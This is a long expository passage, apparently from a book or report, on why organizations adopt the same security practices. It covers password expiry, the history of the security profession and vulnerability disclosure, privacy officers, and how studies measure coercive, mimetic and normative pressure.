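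The figures come from one university and leave out accounts where the researchers couldn't crack a usable password. If the attack would have failed on all of those accounts too, the 41% would drop to about 31% of all the accounts. But the researchers' list of edits was far from complete, so a better program might break more. Expiry stopped this attack on more than half of the accounts, so the study shows a weak benefit rather than none. It can't show whether expiry makes people choose weaker passwords to begin with, because the researchers had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry.

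Even so, password expiry annoys every user every three months, which is hard to justify for a weak benefit, and it does nothing to stop an intruder who does all the damage on the first day. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might be best to drop expiry and ask for a much stronger password instead.

NIST changed its advice seven years later, in June 2017. Some authors date the change to 2016 because a draft appeared that year. *BSI Password Recommendation* (von Stetten, 2025) quotes the new wording, that systems "should not" require people to change passwords arbitrarily, for example periodically. NIST's 2025 revision strengthened this to "shall not", making it a requirement for anyone claiming to follow the standard. Both versions still call for a change when there is evidence that someone else has the password. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) dropped its own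 recommendation of periodic changes in 2020.

### Who still requires them

Nobody seems to have a representative count of organizations that still force regular password changes. The best series comes from Gerlitz and colleagues, who surveyed German companies in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and compared the results with a 2019 survey reported in *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, by Gerlitz, Häring and Smith. Asked to describe their password policy, 39 of 52 companies mentioned expiry in 2019 and 28 of 72 did in 2023. The share of companies that required a change every 90 days fell from 33.3% to 6.2%.

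Some respondents forgot to mention the rule, though. When the 2023 survey asked directly, 45% of 80 companies still had it. The true share among German companies was probably higher, since Gerlitz and colleagues recruited through the BSI's own newsletter, whose readers are more likely than most to know what the BSI recommends. The share may well have fallen in the more than three years since, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) notes that media outlets still urge people to change their passwords every 1 February.

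If expiry had spread purely by cascade, the 2010 study should have weakened it more, and sooner. One explanation is that few managers read computer science papers, so the evidence wasn't public in the sense the model requires. But most companies in the German survey read a newsletter from the agency that had changed its position, and they gave other reasons.

Of the 36 who explained in 2023 why they kept password expiry, 17 said it improved security. Others said somebody still demanded it; five cited official requirements, four their chief executive or internal policy, and three their customers. Only two said it was best practice or that the BSI recommended it. One company that was dropping the rule said it still had to convince the auditor. These answers look more like the coercive pressure of laws and contracts than like copying. The payment card standard fits this reading, since version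 4.0 still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only proof of identity, unless the company continuously monitors accounts for signs of risk.

Stated reasons are a poor guide to why a company adopted a practice, because a manager who believes that password expiry improves security may believe it only because everyone did it. The 2019 survey found that many policies matched the BSI's recommendations, which at the time still included regular password changes. The software company d.vinci cited the BSI's advice as the reason for its 90-day rule, and dropped the rule in May 2021, 15 months after the BSI dropped the advice. Deferring to an authority in this way is closer to copying prominent organizations than to copying what most companies do, and it's hard to separate from following professional norms.

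Companies can also end up with the same policy without copying one another, because they leave the same software defaults in place. In *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators* (2023), Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed eleven administrators and found that their software's default settings influenced their password policies. Windows networks, for instance, have long come with a default password lifetime of 42 days, so companies that never change the setting all have the same one.

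The broad history suggests that expiry spread through copying and deference, and that audits, contracts and settings then kept it in place, though for any single company this explanation would be only a guess.

The companies' policies also ended up less alike than the word "copying" suggests. In the 2019 survey, only seven of 83 companies used the most common combination of length, character types and expiry. A study cited by Gerlitz and colleagues found 73 different password policies among 120 popular websites. The idea that a password policy should contain certain elements spread, but companies chose the numbers themselves.

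### When copying is a good bet

Companies can still have good reason to copy. A dental clinic can't recruit 1,800 companies to find out whether a control works, and if it insisted on evidence before doing anything, it would have no security at all. Copying takes almost no resources. In the cascade example, a company that joins late would be wrong one time in five if it copied and one time in three if it relied on its own verdict, so copying is the better choice for that company, even though the field as a whole could have done much better.

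This reply depends on whom the clinic copies. Copying works if at least some of the earlier adopters had evidence of their own, which was plausible for Google's security keys and doubtful for password expiry. It also works better if the other companies face similar attackers. A clinic can safely follow everyone else in installing software updates promptly, since the same flaws threaten all of them, but if it copies a large bank's network, it may spend its whole budget on attackers who have no interest in clinics. Someone also has to keep checking whether the practice is still justified, because one that made sense in 1985 can continue after the reasons for it are gone. Annual security training, which seems to change behaviour rather little, may be another example.

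A clinic could try to avoid the crowd's mistakes by copying only expert bodies. That would have led it to adopt forced password changes in 2003 and drop them in 2017. The expert body was no better informed than the crowd until somebody ran the test, and no single company had much reason to pay for a test that would help all the others just as much. The test wasn't especially expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran it 25 years after the Defense Department's guideline and used two computers for the cracking.

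## Normative pressure and the professional security community

A dental clinic that can't test a password policy itself may hire someone to write one. That person brings habits from earlier employers, answers learned for a certification exam and opinions picked up at conferences. Other companies hire people with similar backgrounds, so their policies can turn out alike even if no regulator requires it and no company looks at what the others do.

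DiMaggio and Powell traced normative pressure mainly to professionalization, by which they meant the collective effort of an occupation's members to define how they work, control who joins and justify their autonomy.

### Shared training and professional networks

Normative pressure reaches companies through formal training and professional networks. Training teaches people the same ideas of good practice before they take a job, and networks such as associations, conferences and mailing lists carry new ideas between employers afterwards. Hiring strengthens both, because employers who recruit from the same places end up with managers who see problems in similar ways. A bank's security officer may therefore have more in common with the security officer at the pump manufacturer than with the bank's own head of marketing.

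DiMaggio and Powell made four predictions about this kind of pressure:

- **Reliance on credentials.** The more an organization relies on academic credentials when it chooses staff, the more it will come to resemble others in its field.
- **Membership of associations.** The more its managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it will resemble the others.
- **Professionalization.** The more professionalized a field is, the more alike its members will become.
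- **Structuration.** The same holds for a field with denser dealings among its members and a clearer order of dominance.

The prediction about credentials has to be extended to include certificates, because security employers often care more about them than about degrees. Even then it is hard to test. Companies that hire certified staff also tend to be larger and face more audits, so their policies might be alike anyway. A better test would be to follow a security officer who changes jobs. Under normative pressure, the officer would keep recommending a practice even if the new employer's customers and rivals didn't care about it.

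Surveys offer weaker evidence. Kam, Mattson and Goel (2019), in *A Cross Industry Study of Institutional Pressures on Organizational Effort*, asked managers and professional staff in banking, health care, retail and higher education about the pressures in their industry and their employer's efforts to make staff aware of security. People who perceived stronger informal norms generally also perceived more effort, but the link was stronger in some industries than in others. Kam and colleagues had expected this variation because the informal penalties differ. Customers may leave an online shop that ignores the payment card standard, but patients seldom leave a hospital because it ignores OCTAVE, a method of assessing security risks.

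The same people rated both the pressure and the effort, so someone with a generally good opinion of their employer's security might score both highly. The card standard also rests on contracts, so a link between "norms" and effort in this survey might not come from the profession.

### From the Morris worm to the security officer

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between machines and slowed or crashed thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators who worked out how to stop it had trouble telling one another, partly because many had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), to give people a single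 place to report security problems. Other organizations set up their own teams. After another worm in 1989 showed how poorly the teams coordinated, several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990, which has since grown to more than 700 member teams.

CERT/CC and FIRST connected security staff with one another, and common training followed. In 1989 several computing associations founded the body now called ISC2, which introduced the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certification in 1994. Today a candidate must pass an exam, show five years of relevant paid work (a degree can replace one of them), get a certified member's endorsement, and accept a code of ethics. The exam covers eight subjects, from managing risk to writing secure software, so CISSP holders at a bank and a clinic have studied the same material.

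In 1994 a Russian programmer, Vladimir Levin, and his accomplices transferred about $10 million out of the accounts of Citibank's customers. After the theft, the bank's parent company hired Steve Katz, whom people in the field usually regard as the first chief information security officer. Other companies could then copy the job title as well as a set of practices.

Many of the people who knew most about breaking into computers were hackers outside this career path. They explored other people's systems out of curiosity, for status or for gain, often illegally. Jeff Moss, himself a hacker, started the DEF CON conference for them in 1993 and Black Hat, a conference aimed at companies, in 1997.

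Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* draws on dozens of interviews and archives to explain how hackers became employable within about a decade. Hackers argued that publishing flaws openly served users. They also changed their image with publicity stunts, help from journalists and the terms "white hat" for someone who works within the law, "black hat" for someone who works outside it, and "grey hat" for someone in between. Some dropped their pseudonyms so that employers could see what they had done. In 2000 the L0pht, a well-known hacking group from Boston, merged with the security firm @stake. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*, @stake produced a new generation of experts, including Alex Stamos, later Facebook's chief security officer.

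A writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog who was present for much of this history thought Goerzen and Coleman had captured it very well, but people with successful careers tend to remember their success as earned. Demand for security staff was rising anyway with the dotcom boom, the fear of computer failures in 2000 and the attacks of September 2001. Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge this, but doubt that employers would have trusted hackers without their earlier efforts. That is plausible, though no one can test it.

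### The dispute over full disclosure

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* began as a norm in this community and is now common company policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the practice as gathering information from people who find flaws and coordinating how others receive it. Usually the finder tells the software's vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the public learns of the flaw when the fix is ready or a deadline has passed. A company adopts the norm by publishing an address for reports and promising to answer them and not to sue people who report in good faith. Some companies also pay finders a bug bounty.

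In the early 1990s, norms about disclosure spread mainly through CERT/CC. It passed reports to vendors and published advisories, but the advisories were often vague, and CERT/CC could do little to hurry slow vendors. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a flaw without waiting for an intermediary. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, recount that the first archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory, and that a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the post's author for leaving out the "legal noise". People posted from NASA as well as from hackers' private domains.

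On Bugtraq, people who found flaws could punish a vendor in a way CERT/CC had not, by publishing the details and embarrassing it in front of its customers. Supporters of this *full disclosure* argued that attackers often knew of the flaws already, that administrators needed the details to check their own systems, and that vendors would not act without this pressure. Opponents replied that it helped attackers, and that threatening a vendor with publication amounted to extortion. In NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure*, a CERT official named Hernan objected in particular to publishing attack code, which he thought went beyond what anyone needed to secure a system.

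Much of the dispute depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If rediscovery is rare, keeping quiet protects users. In 2017 researchers at RAND estimated, from a private collection of secret flaws, that outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of them after a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and phone software and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. Both figures suggest that most flaws stay secret for a while if the finder says nothing. But neither includes discoveries by attackers who use a flaw quietly, the people supporters of disclosure worried about most.

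Microsoft was the main target of the campaign. In March 1997 a programmer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that the problem was a security flaw. That summer its staff met three of its sharpest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One of them called it a "good first effort", while another, Peiter Zatko of the L0pht, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. Hackers kept releasing tools that made the flaws hard to deny. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired former critics. One of them, Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, founded a conference where hackers spoke to Microsoft's engineers.

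Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers with much of this change. But two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had also done heavy damage to Microsoft's customers in 2001. If the shaming did cause the change, it took at least five years.

Vendors could also punish researchers by suing them. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from the security company ISS to describe a flaw in Cisco's routers at Black Hat. Cisco and ISS took him to court the same day, and he agreed to a permanent ban on discussing it further. A few months later Cisco's competitor Juniper hired him. One DShield reader wrote that most vendors had ignored or threatened him when he reported flaws privately, so he then published everything, including a working attack. Legal threats may therefore have encouraged some of the public disclosure that vendors were trying to stop.

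### Deadlines

The two sides gradually settled on a fixed deadline. In 2000 a hacker calling himself Rain Forest Puppy published version 2 of his RFPolicy, which gave a software maintainer five working days to respond before the finder was free to go public. CERT/CC adopted a deadline the same year. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix, though it may move the date if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

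A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor much as an inspection pressures a company deciding whether to comply with a rule. Suppose that rushing out a fix costs $200,000, and that the vendor loses $1 million if the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. If there is a 5% chance that somebody else will expose the flaw within the next few months, waiting has an expected cost of only $50,000, so the vendor waits. If the finder has credibly promised to publish, the chance of exposure is close to 100%, so the vendor hurries. A finder with a reputation for publishing on the promised date can apply this pressure without legal authority.

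Agreement on the principle took much longer. Shepherd (2003) found that after almost a decade of debate there was still no "formal, accepted, and enforced standard of practice". In 2002, Steven Christey of the research organization MITRE and Chris Wysopal, formerly of the L0pht, had proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but the draft expired.

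Christey (2007) later explained on Bugtraq why he had left both that draft and RFPolicy off a list of guidelines for vendors. He cited a Department of Homeland Security document instead because he thought vendors were more likely to respond to the department, or to big-name vendors, than to a pseudonymous author little known outside the industry. The community had developed the norm but needed somebody with more standing to bring it to companies that didn't read Bugtraq.

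Google became one such carrier. In 2010 its engineer Tavis Ormandy published a flaw in Windows after giving Microsoft five days' notice. According to eWeek's *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*, Microsoft replied that attackers could easily get around his suggested workaround, and that this showed it had needed more time. Ormandy said he had acted on his own, not for Google. But in 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, and gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. Vendors could hardly dismiss Google as an anonymous hacker, and suing it would have been expensive.

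Project Zero reported that vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Since July 2025, the team has also publicly named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, without giving the technical details.

These are Google's own figures, and they come mostly from large vendors with capable security teams. In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied a broader set of vendors, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a fix rose from 1% to 2.5%, the median time to a fix would fall from about ten weeks to about four. Finders don't choose at random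 which flaws to publish, so the flaws themselves may explain part of the difference, but the direction fits what supporters of deadlines had predicted.

### Standards and laws

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard on how vendors should handle flaws internally in 2013 and one on disclosure in 2014. Katie Moussouris, who had worked at @stake before joining Microsoft, helped edit both. Her career is a good example of the network channel, since the same person carried the norm from a hackers' firm into a large vendor and from there into an international standard. Governments then began to require parts of the practice:

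| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator demands it | None of its own |
| US Binding Operational Directive 20-01 (2020) | Federal civilian agencies, which must publish a disclosure policy | Oversight within the government |
| UK product security law (in force since 2024) | Makers of connected consumer products, which must publish a contact for reports | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
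| EU Cyber Resilience Act (this duty applies from December 2027) | Makers of products with digital elements, which must have a coordinated disclosure policy | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

Vendors' legal threats against researchers also lost some force in 2022, when the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still bring civil suits.

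Many companies therefore now face the norm as coercive pressure, even though a professional community developed it. DiMaggio and Powell allowed for such mixtures, since they thought states often assign professions as much power as professions build for themselves. Peer pressure alone seems to have been weak outside the software industry. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked makers of connected consumer devices such as cameras and doorbells. It found that fewer than 10% had a disclosure policy in 2018 and 27% had one in 2022. Many of these makers came from household goods rather than software and probably employed few people who had read Bugtraq.

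### Privacy officers

Privacy officers belong to a neighbouring occupation that developed at about the same time. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the first study in fifteen years of how companies actually manage privacy, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders. They largely agreed with critics that American privacy law was weak, incomplete and confusing, but found that the leading companies were doing more than the law's text required.

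They attribute this to both the profession and outside pressure. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but companies could not tell exactly what it would object to, so they needed someone to judge what customers expected. Privacy officers worked this out by comparing notes with one another. Breach-notification laws and bad publicity helped them get attention and money from senior managers. On this account, vague rules gave the profession more influence than precise ones would have, because a company can follow a precise rule without an expert to interpret it.

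In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) extended the research to companies under other laws and regulators. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, reported that privacy officers had the most influence in Germany and the United States, while companies in France and Spain more often treated privacy as paperwork for the regulator. German law requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and restricts their power to dismiss that officer. German officers therefore owed some of their influence to precise legal protection, so vague law is at most one way to strengthen a profession.

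Because the interviewees had reputations as leaders, these studies describe what privacy officers can achieve rather than what most of them do. The officers were also describing their own importance. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) studied the people lower in the company who design products, and argued that privacy officers alone can't make privacy part of a company's routine. Many of the engineers he interviewed thought of privacy narrowly, for instance as encryption, and had little contact with the privacy staff. Privacy departments can therefore become similar through a shared professional norm while their companies' products still differ.

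### Whether security is a profession

Security professionals, unlike doctors and lawyers, do not control who may practise, so anyone may call themselves a security expert and companies may put whomever they like in charge of security. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) considered whether this should change in the United States. According to *Cybersecurity not ready for professionalization*, the council concluded that the workforce was too broad and diverse to treat as a single occupation or profession, although the work required specialized knowledge and advanced training. The council advised professionalizing a security occupation only if the occupation was stable and well defined, its workers had shortcomings that professionalization could remedy, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

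One drawback of entry rules is that they keep people out. A rule requiring a degree and a clean record might have excluded many of the hackers who shaped the disclosure norm. Exams also go out of date as attacks change.

Entry to the profession is still largely open. About 156,000 people held the CISSP, the field's best-known certificate, in 2022. ISC2 estimated the world's security workforce at 4.7 million that year, so about one worker in thirty held it. Holders are probably more common among the senior staff who write policies. Since 2005 the US Defense Department has required approved certificates for many security jobs, which again uses state power to support the profession. The UK Cyber Security Council, which received a royal charter in 2021, awards chartered titles similar to those of engineers, but they aren't required to work in the field.

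Weak entry control undermines the training channel more than the network channel. Bugtraq users didn't need a certificate, and they still developed expectations about how vendors should behave, though they couldn't expel anyone who ignored those expectations.

### Power inside the company

Normative pressure can change a company's practices only if the company listens to its professionals. A security officer who wants to delay a product for a month is usually arguing with people who bring in revenue. In a 2025 survey of 500 security chiefs by the software company Splunk, 82% said they reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023. The rise is so fast that part of it probably comes from a change in who answered the survey. In the same survey, 21% said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem, which suggests that reporting to the chief executive doesn't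 guarantee that the company will listen.

A skills shortage should give security officers leverage, since a company has more reason to listen to an expert it can't easily replace, but less than it seems to if employers are unwilling to pay for the skills they need. In ISC2's 2025 survey of about 16,000 security workers, 59% said their team had critical or significant skills shortages, up from 44% a year earlier. But more than a third reported budget cuts, and about a quarter reported layoffs.

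Courts have meanwhile made the security chief's job riskier. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million of Uber's users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He was sentenced to probation, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in March 2025.

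The case against Tim Brown of SolarWinds ended differently. Russian spies had used the company's software to get into government networks, and in 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Brown and the company for allegedly misleading investors about security. A judge threw out most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

Sullivan hid a breach from investigators, while the commission accused Brown over what the company had told the public. An officer who fears personal liability has a reason to refuse when a manager suggests keeping a breach quiet, and can point to Sullivan's conviction. The same fear may also lead an officer to spend time on records that would look good in court, or to copy common practice even more closely to avoid blame. The European Union's NIS2 directive instead puts the duty on a company's management body, which must approve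 and oversee the security measures and can be liable for failures. This may give security officers more influence, since the people they need to persuade now share the risk.

### The public or the profession

Sociologists have long disagreed about whom professions serve. Muzio, Brock and Suddaby distinguish a functionalist approach from a conflict-based one in *Professions and Institutional Change*. Functionalists think professions exist because society needs experts it can trust with matters that laypeople can't judge. Conflict theorists think occupations professionalize to gain income and status, and that their talk of public service helps them do so.

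The security profession offers evidence for both sides. Under ISC2's code of ethics, members should resolve conflicts by putting the protection of society first, service to employers second, and the advancement of the profession third. But ISC2 also earns money from certificates, so it has a financial interest in the skills shortage its surveys report. The figures may still be right, but an outside estimate would be more convincing.

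Disclosure is hard to classify as either self-interest or public service, because finders gained reputations and jobs by publishing flaws that users needed fixed. Some hackers saw the new careers as selling out. In the early 2000s, members of an "anti-security" movement argued that knowledge of flaws should stay within the hacker underground. They broke into white hats' systems so often that security professionals came to treat being hacked as a rite of passage.

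Goerzen and Coleman make a different criticism, arguing that hackers who joined the industry "lost their oppositional edge" and that the industry came to define security in a way that suited a narrow set of interests. Stamos made a related point to a conference of security researchers in 2019. He drew a triangle whose small tip was the work of everyone in the room, fixing technical flaws. The large base was what he called abuse, in which people harm others by using a product exactly as its makers built it. Stalking by a former partner is an example. If most security staff learn to look for technical flaws, companies can come to neglect the same problems as well as adopt the same practices.

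## How well the three pressures can be measured and told apart

Around 2021, a mid-sized company had at least four reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication. Its insurer had started to require it, several competitors already used it, its security officer considered it basic practice, and criminals were breaking into similar companies with stolen passwords. If the company adopted it that year, even its managers might not know which of these reasons led them to do it.

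DiMaggio and Powell wrote in 1983 that the three pressures would not always be distinct in practice, although each tends to arise under different conditions (dependence, uncertainty and professionalization).

Knowing which pressure keeps a practice in place matters to anyone who wants it to spread or disappear. If companies keep forced password changes because auditors demand them, another study of passwords will change little until the auditors act on it. If companies are only copying one another, the study might be enough to change what they do.

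### Four causes that move together

In simplified form, a researcher who wants to separate the pressures has to fit an equation like this one:

*adoption = a × C + b × M + c × N + d × T + error*

C, M and N are the strengths of the coercive, mimetic and normative pressure on a company, T is the threat it faces from attackers, and *a* to *d* are the sizes of their respective effects. Suppose C, M and N are always equal, because heavily regulated companies also have well-defended competitors and certified staff. Then *a* = 0.3 with *b* = *c* = 0 fits the data as well as *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.1. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and surveying ten thousand more such companies wouldn't solve it.

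Real pressures don't coincide perfectly, so researchers can usually estimate their effects separately, but imprecisely. If two pressures have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That is about 1.3 times at *r* = 0.5 and more than five times at *r* = 0.9.

The pressures also cause one another. Security professionals developed coordinated disclosure, and governments later wrote it into law. A law that makes a company's competitors adopt a practice also gives the company more competitors to copy. A researcher who compares only companies whose competitors behave alike will attribute some of the law's effect to copying.

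Threats cause a different problem because they can lead to both the pressure and the adoption. Insurers began to demand backups after heavy ransomware losses, which also gave companies their own reason to make them. A study that leaves out T will therefore attribute some of the attackers' influence to the insurers. Copying is just as easy to confuse with a common threat. If two hospitals install offline backups in the month after a gang attacks a third, one may have copied the other, or both may have feared the same gang. The economist Charles Manski described a general version of this difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. When a person behaves like the rest of a group, you can't tell from the resemblance alone whether the group influenced the person or something else influenced them all.

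When companies share a detail that makes no difference to an attacker, it can sometimes rule out a common threat as the reason they share it. In the 2019 survey of German companies, a third required a new password every 90 days. Fear of stolen passwords can explain why they wanted passwords to expire, but not why so many chose 90 days rather than 80 or 100. The number must have come from somewhere else, but that could have been a customer's contract, another company's policy or a textbook.

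### What researchers counted as pressure

Early researchers mostly didn't try to separate the pressures. In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how articles in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's work. Only 26 articles tried to measure any of the pressures and test their effects, and only two of those covered all three. Researchers had studied mimetic pressure far more than the others. Mizruchi and Fein thought this was because copying suited the way North American scholars already thought about organizations, while coercion raised questions about power that many of those scholars neglected.

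They also argued that the other pressures could often explain results credited to copying equally well. For example, a common measure of mimetic pressure is the share of similar organizations that have already adopted a practice. That share would also rise if a regulator were requiring the practice at one company after another, or if graduates of the same course were taking jobs across the industry.

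Shared directors are just as ambiguous. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) classed them as a professional network and therefore as a source of normative pressure. But a director who sits on two boards can also tell one company what the other does, which allows mimetic pressure, and a director appointed by a major lender may be able to insist on a practice, which is coercive pressure.

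### What the pooled studies found

Heugens and Lander combined 234 effect sizes from 51 studies. Each effect size was a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and they corrected the averages for problems such as unreliable measurement. The studies dealt with matters such as takeover defences, hospital services and financial reporting rather than security. Of the 234 effect sizes, 184 concerned the link between a pressure and organizations becoming alike:

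| Pressure | Effect sizes | Average correlation | Range for 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |

All three averages are reliably above zero, but the last column shows how much the correlation varies between settings. In some settings, organizations under stronger coercive or normative pressure seem to have become *less* alike.

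Heugens and Lander wrote in their discussion that mimetic pressure had the strongest link, although their own average for normative pressure is slightly higher. The margins of error overlap, so the figures don't support any ranking. Mimetic pressure looks more consistent, but that may partly reflect how they pooled the data, which gave larger samples more weight. About 97% of the 6.4 million observations on mimetic pressure came from studies of one kind of copying, doing what many others do. A few very large datasets could therefore account for most of the average and the narrow range.

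A correlation of 0.09 means that differences in pressure account for less than 1% of the variation in the outcome (0.09² = 0.008). Suppose that 500 companies face strong pressure, 500 face weak pressure, and half of the 1,000 adopt a practice. With a correlation of 0.09, about 273 of the companies under strong pressure would adopt it, compared with 227 of the others. A government would probably be pleased if a cheap information campaign had that effect, but the correlation would be of little help in predicting what a particular company will do.

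Small correlations can also understate a pressure, because a correlation depends on differences between organizations. Every shop that takes cards faces the card brands' demands. If they all complied, a study of those shops alone would find no correlation between pressure and compliance, even if the demands were the only reason they complied.

The design of the studies probably pushes the figures up too. After allowing for the journal and year of publication, Heugens and Lander found that cross-sectional studies, which observe organizations at a single time, reported correlations about 0.11 higher than studies that followed organizations over time. That difference is larger than any of the three averages. Heugens and Lander suggested that organizations may converge only in certain periods and drift apart in others. A simpler explanation is that cross-sectional studies can't separate the effect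 of pressure from lasting differences between organizations, such as size or the quality of management.

Later studies also reported larger correlations, by about 0.07 per decade. Heugens and Lander suspected that negative findings had become harder to publish as the theory became established. Their check for this bias was weak because only four of the 51 studies were unpublished.

Coercive pressure had an average correlation of 0.16 with organizations adopting similar policies, but only 0.02 with their having similar structures. If this carries over to security, a customer's demands should affect a supplier's password rules more than whom its security officer reports to. Credentials had a correlation of 0.31 with similar policies and professional networks only 0.08, although the credentials figure comes from just seven effect sizes. Copying practices that had worked well for others had a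 correlation close to zero. That agrees with Haunschild and Miner's finding that companies respond to others' results only when these are striking, but their study was one of the 51 studies, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

The remaining 50 effect sizes concerned whether organizations that conform do better. The abstract of Heugens and Lander's 2007 working paper reported that conformity brought symbolic benefits, such as a good reputation, but not substantive ones, such as better financial results. The published version, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), concluded that conformity improved both. The later conclusion fits the working paper's averages better, since these were 0.24 for substantive benefits and 0.18 for symbolic ones, though the substantive benefits varied much more from study to study. Neither version measured whether organizations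 suffered fewer breaches. The association may also arise because successful companies find it easier to pay for whatever others expect of them.

On the pressures themselves, the 2009 article called the influence of social structure on organizations weak.

### Six studies of security

Researchers who turned to security reached conflicting results about which pressure matters:

| Study | Design and sample | Result |
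|---|---|---|
| Hu, Hart and Cooke (2007) | Case study of one multinational | All three pressures present, but normative and mimetic hard to tell apart |
| Hsu, Lee and Straub (2012) | Two-stage survey of 140 Korean organizations | Effect of pressure varied with economic considerations and the organization's capabilities |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues (2015) | Survey of one IT manager at each of 241 American companies | Coercive and normative effects, no clear mimetic effect |
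| AlKalbani and colleagues (2016) | Survey with 294 responses from public organizations in Oman | Positive effects of all three |
| Gallagher and colleagues (2019) | Survey of organizations | Coercive effect strongest, normative weaker, mimetic not significant |
| Jeyaraj and Zadeh (2020) | Annual filings of 87 large organizations and their competitors | Mimetic effect throughout, coercive in the near term, normative in the long term |

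In *The role of external and internal influences on information systems security*, Hu and colleagues closely studied how decisions came about inside one company. They found that regulation, especially the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, was a powerful cause of change. They also found resistance that came mostly from within the company. Staff were used to working from many places and expected new technology to make them more efficient, so they opposed security measures that slowed them down. A single case can't show how common any of this is. But even with this much detail, Hu and colleagues had trouble separating professional norms from copying, which suggests that the two are hard to tell apart.

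*Institutional Influences on Information Systems Security Innovations*, the Korean study, distinguished adopting security management from assimilating it, or making it part of the organization's routine. Hsu, Lee and Straub expected economic considerations to change how strongly pressure affected adoption, and the organization's capabilities to change how strongly it affected assimilation. All six factors they tested had significant effects. On this evidence, two companies can respond very differently to the same demand, so it may be a mistake to look for a single strength for each pressure that holds everywhere.

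Both the American survey *Institutional pressures in security management* and Gallagher and colleagues' *Antecedents of Information Security Activities* find that coercive and normative pressure matter and that mimetic pressure adds little. Jeyaraj and Zadeh's study of filings suggests the opposite. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

### Why the results differ

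The American survey is the easiest to examine, because Cavusoglu and colleagues published their questions. To measure mimetic pressure, they asked managers whether competitors had made large investments in security and ranked it among their highest IT spending priorities. To measure part of normative pressure, they asked nearly the same questions about business partners, so a manager who thinks everybody is spending more on security will agree with both sets.

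The answers overlapped heavily. Competitors' investment had a correlation of 0.70 with partners' investment, which is one half of the normative measure. Partners' investment had a slightly lower correlation with the other half, a company's exposure to professional bodies, publications and conferences. In the part of the analysis that used only coercive and normative pressure, Cavusoglu and colleagues reported that overlap made the variance of the two estimates 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 by the formula above. This overlap makes fine distinctions between the pressures unsafe, though it was not severe by the usual rules of thumb.

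Cavusoglu and colleagues estimated effects on security resources of 0.23 for coercive pressure, 0.21 for normative pressure and 0.07 for mimetic pressure. The mimetic effect was not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.20, so the result doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the other two. The normative and mimetic effects differ by only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The study also used one-tailed tests, which count only an effect in the expected direction. Under the stricter two-tailed test, the normative effect would narrowly miss significance as well.

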